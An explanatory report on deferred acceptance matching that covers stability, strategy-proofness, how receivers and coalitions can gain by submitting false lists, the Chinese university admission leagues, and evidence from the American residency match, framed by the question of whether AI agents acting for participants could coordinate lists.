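# Collusion by AI agents in deferred acceptance matching

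## How deferred acceptance works and what it promises

Deferred acceptance pairs the members of two groups, such as doctors with hospitals or pupils with schools, using ranked lists that the members submit. Nobody on the side that makes the offers can gain by acting alone and submitting a false list, but someone on the side that receives them might. The question is whether that protection holds when participants use AI agents that can talk to one another, coordinate their lists and pay one another.

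The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley set out deferred acceptance in 1962 in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. The paper starts with two problems in college admissions. A college with a fixed number of places has to guess how many of the applicants it admits will come, and applicants who tell a college that it is only their third choice may hurt their chances there. Gale and Shapley's solution was to let all the applications and rejections finish before anybody commits. American hospitals were already using an equivalent method. According to the economist Alvin Roth's *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007), a central clearinghouse began using it in 1952 to place new doctors in their first hospital jobs. The earlier market had broken down. By 1945 hospitals were hiring students almost two years before graduation, and after medical schools stopped this, hospitals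 turned to offers that students had to answer on the spot.

### The procedure on a small market

One side of the market proposes and the other receives. Each proposer makes an offer to the first name on their list. A receiver with several offers tentatively holds the best one and rejects the others. The receiver then rejects the held offer if a better one arrives in a later round. Rejected proposers move on to the next name on their list. When no proposer has an offer left to make, every held offer becomes a match.

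In a modern clearinghouse, each participant submits a ranked list once, and a computer uses it to make offers and rejections for them. This submitted list can differ from the participant's true preferences, meaning the ranking they actually have.

Take three doctors, who propose, and three hospitals with one post each, which receive. Everybody would rather have any partner than none.

| Doctor | True preferences | Hospital | True preferences |
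|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | h1, h2, h3 | h1 | d2, d1, d3 |
| d2 | h2, h1, h3 | h2 | d1, d2, d3 |
| d3 | h1, h2, h3 | h3 | any order |

Suppose all six submit their true preferences. In the first round, d1 and d3 make offers to h1, and d2 makes one to h2. Hospital h1 prefers d1, so it holds d1 and rejects d3. In the second round, d3 makes an offer to h2, which rejects it because it holds d2 and prefers d2. In the third round, d3 makes an offer to h3, which has no other offer and holds d3. Every doctor's offer is now held, so the process ends with the matching d1-h1, d2-h2, d3-h3.

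Two of the doctors have their first choice, but hospitals h1 and h2 each have their second. Swapping their doctors would give both hospitals their first choice, and the matching would become d1-h2, d2-h1, d3-h3. Much of what follows depends on the difference between these two matchings.

### Stability, and who gets the better of it

A blocking pair is a proposer and a receiver who prefer each other to the partners they have. A matching is stable if it contains no blocking pair and leaves no one with a partner they find unacceptable. Stability matters in practice because a doctor and a hospital who form a blocking pair can telephone each other and ignore the official result. Several regions of the British National Health Service once built their own clearinghouses, each with a different method, and Roth found that the unstable methods had largely failed while the stable ones lasted.

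Both matchings above are stable. In the first, only d3 wants to move, but h1 and h2 both prefer the doctor they have. In the second, d1 would rather be at h1, d2 would rather be at h2, and d3 still wants to move, but h1 and h2 each have their first choice and would refuse. The other four ways of filling all three posts each contain a blocking pair, so these two are the only stable matchings in this market.

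Deferred acceptance always ends in a stable matching. If a doctor prefers some hospital to the one they ended up with, they must have proposed to it earlier and been rejected. The hospital rejected them for someone it liked better, and hospitals only replace a doctor with one they prefer, so it still prefers its final match to the doctor it rejected.

This guarantee applies to the submitted lists, which are the only information the computer uses. If the lists are false, the outcome is stable with respect to them but may not be stable with respect to the true preferences.

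Gale and Shapley also showed which stable matching deferred acceptance produces. A hospital is a stable partner of a doctor if at least one stable matching pairs them. When doctors propose, every doctor gets the best of their stable partners, which is surprising because the doctors compete with each other for posts. Gale and Shapley prove this by showing that no hospital ever rejects a doctor who is one of its stable partners. Suppose the first such rejection occurs when hospital h rejects doctor d in favour of doctor e, and let M be a stable matching that pairs d with h. No stable partner has rejected e before this point, so e prefers h to any other stable partner. In M, e is not matched with h and is therefore worse off than with h, while h prefers e to d. So e and h are a blocking pair in M, which contradicts the assumption that M is stable.

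The same matching is the worst stable matching for every receiver. If another stable matching gave hospital h someone worse than d, the doctor it gets from deferred acceptance, then d would also have a worse partner, because h is the best stable partner d has. So d and h would block that matching. *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the 2012 Nobel prize in economics, describes this as a polarisation of interests. If the employers propose, all employers agree that the outcome is the best stable one and all applicants that it is the worst. The reverse holds if the applicants propose.

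This conflict is limited because the same people go unmatched in every stable matching, a result that Roth credits to McVitie and Wilson. The choice of stable matching can therefore change whom people are matched with, but not whether they are matched.

### Why a single proposer can tell the truth

A procedure is strategy-proof for a side if no one on that side can ever gain by submitting a false list alone. To put it exactly, write $\varphi_i(L_i, L_{-i})$ for the partner that participant $i$ gets after submitting list $L_i$ while everyone else submits the lists $L_{-i}$, and let $P_i$ be the true preferences of $i$. Strategy-proofness for a side requires, for every $i$ on that side and for all $L_i$ and $L_{-i}$,

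$$\varphi_i(P_i, L_{-i}) \succeq_i \varphi_i(L_i, L_{-i}),$$

where $\succeq_i$ means that $i$, judging by true preferences, likes the first partner at least as much as the second. Economists say that truth is a dominant strategy. The condition has to hold for any lists the others might submit, including false ones and ones they have agreed among themselves. Other people's lies can still cost a truthful doctor a good post, but no lie of the doctor's own would win it back.

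The definition considers changes to only one list at a time, so it does not cover doctors who change their lists together. It also counts only the partner that $i$ gets, not secret payments or favours to a friend.

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the proposers. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) explains why using menus. A proposing doctor's menu is the set of hospitals the doctor could get by submitting different lists while everyone else's lists stay fixed. The doctor's own list doesn't affect the menu. Deferred acceptance gives the doctor whichever hospital on the menu ranks highest on the submitted list, so a truthful list gets the doctor their favorite hospital on the menu.

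The menu is also easy to work out. It consists of every hospital that prefers the doctor to whomever it gets when the procedure is run without that doctor and with the hospitals proposing. Without d3, h1 gets d2 and h2 gets d1. Both prefer those doctors to d3, so the menu for d3 is only h3, and no list would get d3 a better post. Without d1, h1 and h2 both end up making offers to d2, who takes h2, so h1 gets d3 and h3 is left empty. Since h1 prefers d1 to d3 and h2 prefers d1 to d2, all three hospitals are on the menu for d1, who gets h1, the highest of them on d1's true list.

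The remaining step, and the hardest, is to prove that deferred acceptance gives each doctor their favorite hospital on the menu. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved this at about the same time as Roth (1982), whose proof in *The Economics of Matching* works backwards from the last round. Suppose one doctor lies and ends up no worse off than if they had told the truth. Roth first shows that it is enough to consider lies that put the hoped-for hospital at the top of the list, and then that such a lie leaves no other doctor worse off either. It follows that no hospital receives an offer it would not have received if the doctor had told the truth.

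A doctor matched in the last round of the truthful run keeps the same hospital after the lie. That hospital had no other offers, since a rejected rival would have needed a further round. In the small market, this pair is d3 and h3. A doctor matched earlier, such as d1, also keeps the same hospital. Hospital h1 rejected d3 in the truthful run to keep d1. After the lie, d3 still ends up at h3, so d3 must still have applied to h1 and been rejected, and only d1 could have kept d3 out. Repeating this step back to the first round shows that every remaining doctor, including the liar, keeps the same hospital, so the liar gains nothing.

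None of this is clear from the usual description of the procedure as a series of offers and rejections. Gonczarowski and colleagues define precisely what counts as a slight rewording of that description and prove that none would make it clear. A participant or AI agent that knows only the rounds has to take the result on trust or work through some nontrivial mathematics.

### Why no stable procedure protects both sides

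Deferred acceptance is stable but not strategy-proof for everybody, and Roth proved in the 1982 paper that no stable procedure is. The original proof uses a market with three participants on each side. The proof in the later survey uses only two on each side, who are in effect d1, d2, h1 and h2 of the market above.

If a procedure always produces a matching that is stable for the submitted lists, it must choose one of the two stable matchings when everyone submits their true list.

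Suppose the mechanism chooses the stable matching the doctors prefer, d1-h1 and d2-h2. Now suppose h1 submits a list with only d2 on it. If h1 went empty, d2 would have to be at h2, because otherwise d2 and h1 would block. But then d1 would be at h3 or unmatched, and d1 and h2 would block. So h1 must get d2, and the only stable matching left is d1-h2 and d2-h1. By misreporting its preferences, h1 gets its first choice instead of its second.

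If the procedure instead chooses the matching the hospitals prefer, d1 can submit a list with only h1 on it. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, the only stable matching is then d1-h1 and d2-h2, so this time the doctor gains. Whichever matching the procedure picks, someone can gain by lying about their preferences.

A designer can choose which side is able to gain by lying. When doctors propose, no doctor can gain by lying alone, so only a hospital can profit from a lie of its own. Hospitals are then the receiving side, and a receiver never gains by misstating its first choice. This report next tests how much receivers can gain from false lists, then turns to coalitions of proposers, which the single-proposer theorem does not cover.

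Real hospitals fill several posts, and Roth showed in 1985 that no stable procedure makes truthful ranking a dominant strategy for all such hospitals, even if the hospitals propose. The 1982 paper wrongly treats its results as carrying over unchanged to this case. Truthful ranking is still a dominant strategy for applicants who each want one job, provided the applicants propose.

### Where it is in use, and whose lists are strategic

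The largest well-known case is the American residency match. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) places medical graduates in hospital training posts, and its *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) reports 53,373 registered applicants and 44,344 positions, of which 41,482 were filled. Hospitals proposed until the late 1990s, but since 1998 the match has used an algorithm in which applicants propose. Both sides rank by their own judgement, and according to the NRMP's *How a Match Works*, both enter confidential lists of their true preferences. Both sides could therefore falsify their lists, but hospitals, unlike applicants, have no guarantee that honest ranking is their best strategy.

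The NRMP's algorithm also differs slightly from the textbook one because it lets couples rank pairs of jobs. With couples in the market, a stable matching may not exist. The theorems above therefore strictly describe a simplified version of the residency match, although Roth reports that a stable matching almost always exists in practice.

The basic model assumes that wages are a fixed part of each job and that no other money changes hands. This describes the residency match fairly well, because hospitals set their wages before the market opens. A payment between two participants outside the procedure would violate the assumption.

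In school choice, pupils propose and schools receive, but the schools are often not strategic. Law or city policy may fix a school's ranking of pupils, for example by giving priority to those with a sibling already there, so the head teacher has no list to falsify. Much of the theory, including the work of Gonczarowski and colleagues, assumes this. But Roth, who helped design the deferred acceptance systems that New York and Boston adopted in the 2000s, described New York's schools as active players and Boston's as passive. In Boston, the main attraction of deferred acceptance was that families would no longer have to game the system, as the old procedure had pushed them to do.

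Roth suggested in 1982 that even institutions that choose how to rank applicants have less scope than individuals to lie undetected. A college that ranks by grades or exam scores leaves records that can be checked, and courts already examine admissions decisions for racial discrimination. This is a reason to let individuals propose and to police the institutions, and it is strongest where the criteria are public. A residency programme that ranks applicants on the impression they made at interview is much harder to check.

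### What a delegated agent does

An AI agent forms or submits a list, or negotiates, on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies markets made up entirely of large language models acting for principals.

An agent must first find out what its principal wants. A doctor may tell her agent that she wants a strong surgical programme near her parents, and the agent has to turn this into a ranking of perhaps fifteen hospitals, some of which she has never mentioned. The theorems don't cover mistakes at this step. Strategy-proofness guarantees a doctor the best available result if the agent submits her true ranking. If the agent has misread her preferences, the procedure will give her the best available result for the wrong ranking.

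The agent then submits a list, and the guarantee applies to this step. An agent for a single proposer has no reason to submit anything but the ranking it has formed, but an agent for a receiver may have one. Some experiments isolate this step. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), for example, draws each student's values for the schools at random and uses one instance of a language model per student to report a ranking to a procedure in which the students propose. Because the model is given the preferences, the experiment tests whether it reports them truthfully, not whether it could have discovered them.

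An agent may also talk to other agents. Hoshino and colleagues compare clearinghouses with markets in which agents negotiate freely without a central procedure, but agents could do both by agreeing on what each will submit before the lists go in. People can do this too, but a doctor would have to find strangers who want the same few posts, work out whose list would have to change, and trust them to go through with it. Software acting for thousands of applicants might do the first two easily. The theorem for single proposers does not cover lists that agents have agreed on together.

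## Testing the receiving side: what false lists can gain

The proof that no stable procedure protects both sides relied on hospital h1 submitting a false list in the three-doctor market. h1 listed only d2 and got its first choice instead of its second.

This lie is a truncation: it cuts acceptable partners off the bottom of the list. In the first round, d1 and d3 make offers to h1, which rejects both, and d2 makes an offer to h2. In the second round, d1 and d3 make offers to h2, which prefers d1 and so rejects d3 and d2, whose offer it was holding. In the third round, d2 makes an offer to h1 and d3 makes one to h3, and both are accepted. The result is d1-h2, d2-h1, d3-h3, the other stable matching. By rejecting d1, h1 started a chain of rejections that led d2 to make it an offer.

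Hospital h1 could also use permutation, which means listing everybody but in the wrong order. Suppose h1 submits d2, d3, d1. In the first round it holds d3 and rejects d1. Then d1 goes to h2 and displaces d2, who goes to h1 and displaces d3, who tries h2 without success and ends up at h3. The matching is the same as before, but permutation works here only because d3 also applied to h1. A hospital that lists everybody can't reject its only applicant, so h1 needed d3 to hold while d1 went elsewhere. If d3 were not in the market, only truncation would work.

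Hospital h2 also moves from its second choice to its first, although it submits a truthful list. Both d1 and d2 drop from their first choice to their second.

Both lies can backfire. Suppose h2's first choice were d2 instead of d1. Then h2 would never reject d2. An honest list would match h1 with d1, but listing only d2 would leave its post empty, and the permuted list would match it with d3, its last choice.

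### Why receivers can all gain at once

David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor showed in 1985 that the receivers can together obtain the stable matching that is best for them, even though the proposers make the offers. Each receiver works out who its best stable partner is and cuts everybody below that partner from its list. Shen, Tang and Deng extended the result to any group of receivers in *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (2020). If the members shorten their lists in this way and everybody else is honest, each member gets its best stable partner.

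Shen and colleagues first prove that the outcome is still stable for the true preferences. Suppose it is not, so that some proposer p and receiver r would rather have each other than what they got. If r has a partner, r ranks p above that partner. Truncation removes names only from the bottom, so p must still be on r's submitted list. But then p and r also form a blocking pair for the submitted lists, which deferred acceptance never allows.

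The other possibility is that r has no partner. The receivers' best matching is still stable for the truncated lists, and the same people go unmatched in every stable matching, so r has no partner in the receivers' best matching either. Since r has no stable partner to cut below, r submits its true list, and p and r would again block.

Each liar has a partner in the receivers' best matching, so it also has one in this outcome. It can't get anyone worse than its best stable partner, because it has cut everyone worse from its list. It can't get anyone better, because the outcome is stable for the true preferences.

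The members of such a group have nothing to bargain over. The mathematician John Conway proved that if every receiver gets whichever partner it prefers from any two stable matchings, the result is also a stable matching. One receiver's improvement therefore never requires another receiver to do worse, so nobody needs a side payment to join, and only the proposers end up worse off.

The members don't need an agreement because, as Shen and colleagues point out, each one gets the same partner it could have got by lying alone. *Sisterhood in the Gale-Shapley Matching Algorithm* (Gonczarowski and Friedgut, 2013) proved that if no lying receiver ends up worse off, then no honest receiver does either, and no proposer ends up better off.

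Shen and colleagues also show that the truncated lists are a strong Nash equilibrium among the liars. This means that if everyone else's lists stay the same, no liar can gain by changing their own list, and no group of liars can change their lists together so that every member gains.

Some other equilibria make little sense. If everybody lists only the partner they have in some matching, that matching can be an equilibrium outcome however bad it is, as long as nobody finds their partner unacceptable. *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings* (Bailey and Tovey, 2025) removes these cases by assuming that people dislike lying and never tell a bigger lie than they need to, where the size of a lie is the number of pairs of names it puts in the wrong order. Under this assumption, every equilibrium gives the receivers' best matching, and the receivers reach it without communicating.

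An outcome that favours the receivers is not by itself evidence that they colluded, because receivers who each lied separately would produce the same outcome. But Bailey and Tovey assume that everyone knows everyone else's true preferences, which no hospital in a real match does.

### Finding the best lie for one receiver

A receiver that wants to truncate its list has to know where to cut. Teo, Sethuraman and Tan (1999), in *Gale-Shapley Stable Marriage Problem Revisited*, give a simple method. The receiver rejects every offer it gets as the procedure runs, and the proposer it likes best among those it rejected is its best stable partner. In the three-doctor market, h1 would reject d1 and d3. h2 would then drop d2 for d1, and d2 would propose to h1 and be rejected too. h1 prefers d2 to the other two, so d2 is its best stable partner.

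To see why this works, compare it with a run in which the receiver truncates just below its best stable partner. The two runs are identical until that partner makes an offer, which must happen in both because the receiver ends up with that partner in the truncated run. Suppose a better proposer also made an offer. By truncating below that proposer, the receiver would get a partner at least as good as that proposer in a matching that is stable for the true preferences. This is impossible, because the best stable partner is by definition the best the receiver can get in such a matching.

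The method runs deferred acceptance once, so it takes little computation. If the receiver could watch offers arrive and then start again, it wouldn't need to know anyone else's preferences. But in a clearinghouse that collects lists only once, the receiver has to simulate the run, which requires everyone else's list. Teo and colleagues assume that the receiver has these lists.

Truncation is still the natural way for a receiver to lie when it has less information. *Optimal Truncation in Matching Markets* (Coles and Shorrer, 2013) builds on a result by Roth and Uriel Rothblum for certain symmetric markets in which receivers do not know the others' preferences. In these markets, a receiver's best list is some truncation of its true one, and swapping two acceptable partners doesn't help. Truncating may get the receiver a better partner, but it risks leaving the receiver with nobody. AI agents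 that pooled what they knew about applicants' lists could reduce that risk.

A receiver with only one stable partner gains nothing from any of these lies, and the next section looks at how common that is.

### When every list must be complete

Some markets don't allow truncation, so a false list can only be a permutation of the true one. Teo and colleagues studied one such market, in which Singapore's Ministry of Education places primary school leavers in secondary schools. Every pupil must be given a place, and a school with free places can't refuse a pupil.

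Their algorithm for the best permutation also starts from the honest list. It runs the procedure and records every proposer who makes the receiver an offer. The receiver can get any of these proposers by moving that one to the top of its list. Each changed list may attract offers from new proposers, so the algorithm runs the procedure again with each such list and records any new proposers. When no new ones appear, the best proposer recorded is the best that any permutation can get. With $n$ participants on each side, this takes at most $n$ runs.

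In one example with five participants on each side, a receiver that reports its preferences honestly is matched with its fourth choice, and its only other offer comes from its fifth choice. If it moves its fifth choice to the top of its list, it rejects its fourth choice, who goes elsewhere and displaces the receiver's third choice, who then makes the receiver an offer. If the receiver then moves its third choice to the top, it gets that partner. No one new makes it an offer after that, so reordering the list can do no better. Truncating the list could do much better. If the receiver listed only its first choice, the resulting chain of rejections would give all five receivers their first choices.

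The interests of receivers in a group also no longer align. Deng, Shen and Tang (2015) show this in *Coalitional Permutation Manipulations in the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* using an example with four proposers and four receivers, described here as students and universities with one place each.

| Student | True preferences | University | True preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | u1, u4, u2, u3 | u1 | s3, s2, s1, s4 |
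| s2 | u1, u3, u2, u4 | u2 | s1, s4, s3, s2 |
| s3 | u2, u3, u1, u4 | u3 | s2, s3, s1, s4 |
| s4 | u2, u4, u1, u3 | u4 | s4, s1, s3, s2 |

With honest lists, u1 chooses s2 over s1, u2 chooses s4 over s3, and the two rejected students find places at u4 and u3. Both u1 and u2 get their second choice.

Suppose u1 lies by swapping s1 and s2 on its list. It now holds s1 and rejects s2, who goes to u3 and displaces s3, who had come from u2. Then s3, u1's first choice, makes an offer to u1. University u2 can similarly lie by swapping s3 and s4. It holds s3 and rejects s4, who displaces s1 from u4. Then s1, u2's first choice, comes to u2.

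If both universities lie, neither chain starts. University u1 is waiting for u2 to reject s3, and u2 is waiting for u1 to reject s1, but each holds the student the other is waiting for. The rejected students s2 and s4 go to u3 and u4, which are empty, and the procedure stops.

| Who lies | u1 gets | u2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | second choice | second choice |
| Only u1 | first choice | second choice |
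| Only u2 | second choice | first choice |
| Both | third choice | third choice |

Each university wants to be the one that lies, but does better to be honest if the other lies. No pair of complete lists gets both universities their first choice, so they have to settle which of them gains. Communication is useful for that here, and payments or taking turns might be too. If they could truncate their lists, u1 would list only s3, u2 would list only s1, and both would get their first choice.

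Deng and colleagues give an algorithm that finds good joint lies for a group of any size. It starts from the matching that honest lists produce and looks for cycles in which each proposer moves on to the next receiver that would take them. Such a cycle makes every receiver in it better off. The three-doctor market has only one, in which d1 and d2 swap hospitals. Some cycles can happen only after others, and some cannot be brought about by reordering the liars' lists. The algorithm checks this with a test by Kobayashi and Matsui, which decides whether any false lists would lead to a given matching. It carries out the cycles that pass, along with any that must come first, until none are left.

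The result is stable for the true preferences, and no member does worse than under honest reporting. It is also Pareto-optimal, which here means that no other stable matching the group could achieve would help one member without hurting another. The example above has two such results, one for each university that might gain.

The running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the market, which computer scientists count as efficient, but the computation may still be slow in practice. *Stable Nash Equilibria in the Gale-Shapley Matching Game* (2015) gives a running time on the order of $n^6$ steps for an algorithm by Deng and colleagues, where $n$ is the number of participants on each side. For a thousand participants on each side, this is on the order of $10^{18}$ steps in the worst case, although a typical market may need far fewer.

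Deng and colleagues prove that a group can reach any of these matchings with small lies, in which each member moves at most one name up from its true position. They call the resulting lists inconspicuous. To build one, a receiver finds the two proposers it ranks highest among those who make it an offer, and in its true list moves the second to just behind the first. For h1 these are d2 and d3, which gives the list d2, d3, d1 used earlier. Small lies are harder to spot, a problem discussed in the later section on changing the procedure.

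Lists that are both Pareto-optimal and inconspicuous form a Nash equilibrium, so no member gains by breaking the agreement alone. Several members might still gain by breaking it together. A strong Nash equilibrium would rule this out, but one does not always exist when lists must be complete, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Deng and colleagues show that if only deviations leading to another truly stable matching count, every Pareto-optimal matching survives even those that help some members and leave the rest no worse off. They justify this restriction by arguing that university leagues are loose and can't commit their members, so an unstable result would invite further deviations.

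Their last result is that finding false lists that make every member strictly better off is NP-complete, which again suggests that no method is fast in every case. They argue that a coalition is therefore unlikely to form if lying has a downside, since each member would then need a gain of its own. This protection is unreliable for two reasons. NP-completeness concerns the hardest markets, and an ordinary one may be easy. The group can also efficiently find lies that help some members and hurt none, and those who gain could then pay those who only break even to make up for the downside of lying.

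### The Chinese university leagues

Deng and colleagues study permutations because of a real case in Chinese university admissions. Chinese universities rank applicants by their scores in the national entrance exam, so they normally cannot falsify their rankings. From 2003, however, the government let some of them select about 5 percent of their students by their own criteria. Students who did well in a university's own exam got extra marks when they applied there. The university could therefore move a student up its ranking but could not remove anyone from it.

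Universities then began to hold these exams jointly. According to Peking University's *China's top universities start joint entrance exams* (2011), seven universities, including Tsinghua, formed the first league in 2010, and Peking University and others formed a second later that year. By February 2011, three leagues had 29 members between them. The government had encouraged joint exams because they let a student sit one exam for a whole league.

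Deng and colleagues report that many people suspected the leagues of using the exams to manipulate admissions in their members' favour. They write that the Ministry of Education urged the leagues to dissolve in 2015 because the leagues were unfair to universities outside them. Deng and colleagues also write that their theorems confirm this belief.

China's Ministry of Education gave other reasons. Its question-and-answer text *深化改革 规范管理* (2014) announced that all three leagues would end and that universities could no longer test jointly. In it, an official complained that some universities were too keen to skim off the best students, and that the leagues' exams had become a second national exam that burdened pupils and disrupted schools. The text does not mention manipulation of the matching or harm to universities outside the leagues. *这一年，在改革中前行* (Zhang 2015), a review of the year for China's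 *Science and Technology Daily*, confirms that the joint exams ended in 2015 and repeats the ministry's reasons.

The theorems do not show harm to outsiders either. The joint lies that Deng and colleagues construct lead to matchings that are stable for the true preferences and that every receiver likes at least as much as the honest outcome. Universities outside a league would do no worse than before, and some might gain, as h2 did, while any losses would fall on students.

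It is also unclear whether the extra marks were lies. A university that gives them to students who impressed it in its own exam may be reporting its true preferences more accurately than it would by using the national score alone. Deng and colleagues support the suspicion with theorems but offer no admissions data.

They also simplify the matching procedure, saying that the ministry uses deferred acceptance with students proposing. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), most provinces adopted a hybrid called the parallel mechanism, which divides each student's list into bands. A college favors students who list it in a higher band, and ranks those within the same band by score. With a single band this is deferred acceptance, but with several bands students have a reason to think about where they place a college.

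The conflict between members fits what happened to the Peking league. Fudan and Nankai universities left it, and according to Deng and colleagues, both said they could not recruit the students they wanted. The education researcher Xiong Bingqi told Shanghai Daily, in *Fudan opts out of joint pre-admission test*, that it was natural for an alliance to break up when its members compete for the best students. The four-university example has the same conflict, although a shared exam that suited some members badly would also have led them to leave.

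Coordination may have mattered more in the timing of the exams. In 2011 the Tsinghua and Peking leagues held theirs on consecutive days. NDTV's *English dropped from Chinese university exams* reported that in a later year all three leagues held their exams at the same time, which would have forced students to choose one league. Such scheduling limits competition between leagues without anyone falsifying a ranking. China ended the independent admissions programme in 2020 and replaced it with a plan that bases at least 85 percent of an applicant's assessment on the national exam (Sixth Tone, 2020).

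### Receivers with several places

The results so far assume that each receiver has one place. Receivers with several places can gain by lying even if they make the offers. Roth (1985) proves this in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, using a market that has only one stable matching. In that market, college c1 has two places and the other colleges have one each.

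| College | True preferences | Student | True preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (two places) | t1, t2, t3, t4 | t1 | c3, c1, c2 |
| c2 | t1, t2, t3, t4 | t2 | c2, c1, c3 |
| c3 | t3, t1, t2, t4 | t3 | c1, c3, c2 |
| | | t4 | c1, c2, c3 |

When the colleges propose honestly, c1 makes offers to t1 and t2, c2 to t1, and c3 to t3. Student t1 prefers c1 and rejects c2, which then makes an offer to t2. Student t2 prefers c2 and rejects c1, which then makes an offer to t3. Student t3 prefers c1 and rejects c3, which then makes an offer to t1. Student t1 now rejects c1 in favor of c3. College c1 fills its remaining place with t4, so it ends up with t3 and t4, its third and fourth choices.

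Suppose c1 lists only t2 and t4. It makes offers to both, while c2 makes one to t1 and c3 makes one to t3. No student gets a second offer, so the procedure stops at once. College c1 now has t2 instead of t3, which is an improvement as long as it always prefers to exchange a student for one it ranks higher. When c1 was honest, its offer to t1 led c2 to make an offer to t2, and c1 lost t2 as a result. The same lie gives the same matching when the students propose.

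All three colleges prefer this outcome to the only stable matching, since c2 and c3 now have their first choices. But when each receiver has only one place, a 1987 theorem by Demange, Gale and Sotomayor implies that no group of receivers can lie so that every member gets somebody better than its best stable partner.

The lie also makes the matching unstable, whereas truncation by single-place receivers left it stable. College c1 prefers t3 to t4, and t3 prefers c1 to c3, so they are a blocking pair, and c1, the college that lied, has a reason to go back on the result.

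Such a receiver can also rank the applicants honestly but lie about how many places it has. Tayfun Sönmez showed in 1997 that no stable procedure rules this out. In an example with two hospitals and three doctors, hospital A has two places and ranks the doctors x, y, z. Hospital B has one place and ranks them z, x, y. Doctor x prefers B, while y and z prefer A. If the doctors propose and everybody is honest, A gets y and z.

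Suppose A reports only one post. It keeps y and rejects z, who goes to B and displaces x. Then x applies to A, which accepts x and rejects y. B also rejects y, who is left without a post. A has given up y and z for x alone, so it gains only if x is much better. But if the rules let A hire outside the match afterwards, it can offer its hidden post to y, who preferred A from the start, and end up with its two favourite doctors.

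## Estimating how much there is to gain in a real market

Small examples prove that a hospital can gain by submitting a false list, but they don't show how often this would be possible in a market with thousands of hospitals, or how a hospital would know that it could gain.

### Counting stable partners

When everyone is honest, deferred acceptance gives each receiver its worst stable partner. If a receiver's lie leads to another matching that is stable for the true preferences, its new partner is also one of its stable partners. A receiver can therefore gain from such a lie only if it has at least two stable partners.

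An analyst can count these receivers by running the procedure again on the same lists with the receivers proposing, which gives each receiver its best stable partner. A receiver that gets the same partner both times has only one stable partner. In the three-doctor market, h1 and h2 swap doctors between the two runs and h3 gets d3 in both, so two of the three hospitals have something to gain.

When each receiver has one place, the count covers any lie by a single receiver, even one that makes the outcome unstable. It also covers lies by a coalition of receivers if the outcome stays stable. But a coalition can make gains that the count misses if one member accepts a worse match. Suppose h3 prefers d2 to d3, and h1 lists only d3. Then h1 rejects d1, who displaces d2 from h2. Hospital h1 also rejects d2, who ends up at h3, although no stable matching pairs d2 with h3. Hospital h1 gets its last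 choice instead of its second, so it would need some reward from h3.

The count also misses some lies that help receivers with several places. In the last example where college c1 had two places, it gained from a lie even though the market had only one stable matching. For such receivers, the only way to find these lies is to try false lists and check whether the receiver does better.

### Evidence from the American residency match

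In 1999, Roth and Peranson compared the match's current applicant-proposing algorithm, which they designed, with the old one, in which hospital programmes did most of the proposing. They ran both algorithms on the lists that over 20,000 applicants and over 3,000 programmes had submitted in each of five years.

| Year | Applicants whose match differed | Programmes whose match differed | Programmes that might gain by truncating | Programmes that might gain by hiding posts |
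|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 8 |
| 1993 | 16 | 15 | 28 | 24 |
| 1994 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 16 |
| 1995 | 14 | 15 | 36 | 16 |
| 1996 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 32 |

The choice of algorithm affected about 0.1 percent of applicants and 0.5 percent of programmes. Because of couples and other complications, the two matchings aren't exactly the best and worst stable ones, so Roth and Peranson also searched directly for profitable lies. The last two columns give the results with applicants proposing.

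For the truncation column, Roth and Peranson cut every programme's list just above the lowest-ranked applicant it had been getting and ran the match again. They restored the full lists of programmes that did no better, and repeated this until every programme still truncating did better. Some of these programmes gained only because others had truncated too, so the column overstates how many could gain alone. When Roth and Peranson restarted the experiment with half of the 36 programmes from 1995, their estimate fell to 22. Using the same search, they also found up to nine applicants in 1996 who might gain by truncating. No applicant could gain this way in a market without complications such as couples.

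The separate match for thoracic surgeons had about 90 programmes and none of these complications. In three of the five years studied, both algorithms gave the same matching. In each of the other years, two programmes and two applicants got different partners.

A large gain in rank can be worth little to a programme. Some programmes' matches differed by more than 15 places on their lists, and in one case by 191. But Roth and Peranson point out that a programme may see little difference between its 7th and 17th candidates, while an applicant knows very well whether they would rather live in Seattle or Miami. The applicants harmed by a programme's lie may therefore lose more than the programme gains.

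These experiments can miss some profitable lies. Kojima and Pathak's *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2009) proves that a receiver with several places can match the result of any other lie by striking names from anywhere on its list and leaving the rest in order. For example, when the students propose and college c1 is honest, it gets t3 and t4. If it cuts t4 or hides a place, it gets only t3, so Roth and Peranson's tests would find no gain. But if it strikes out only t3, that student goes to c3 and displaces t1, who comes to c1. The college then has t1 and t4, which it prefers to t3 and t4.

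The data also consist of submitted lists, which may already have been false. If participants had truncated their lists skilfully, the two algorithms would agree even though lying had helped them. Roth and Peranson addressed this by simulating markets where they knew the true preferences. Each employer had one post, and preferences were random and unrelated to one another. With more than 10,000 posts and 15 names on each applicant's list, fewer than 0.1 percent of applicants got different partners from the two algorithms. That is close to the share in the real match, so hidden lying isn't needed to explain why so few applicants were affected there.

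### Why short lists leave little to gain

When applicants in the same simulations instead ranked every employer, over 90 percent of them had more than one stable partner in a market with 1,000 on each side.

List length matters because a hospital that rejects a doctor it could have kept gains only if the resulting chain of rejections leads a better doctor to apply to it. If the chain first reaches an empty post, or a doctor with no programmes left on their list, it stops and the hospital has lost a doctor. When each doctor lists a few of several thousand programmes, many posts stay empty and most chains stop before they get back to the hospital.

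Immorlica and Mahdian proved this in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability* (2005) for markets with equal numbers on each side and one place per receiver. Each proposer draws a list of $k$ receivers at random, and some receivers may be more popular than others. Each receiver may rank all the proposers in any order. As the market grows and $k$ stays fixed, the share of receivers with more than one stable partner falls to zero. Because the theorem is about stable partners, it limits the gains of coalitions as well as single liars, with the same exception for members who accept a loss.

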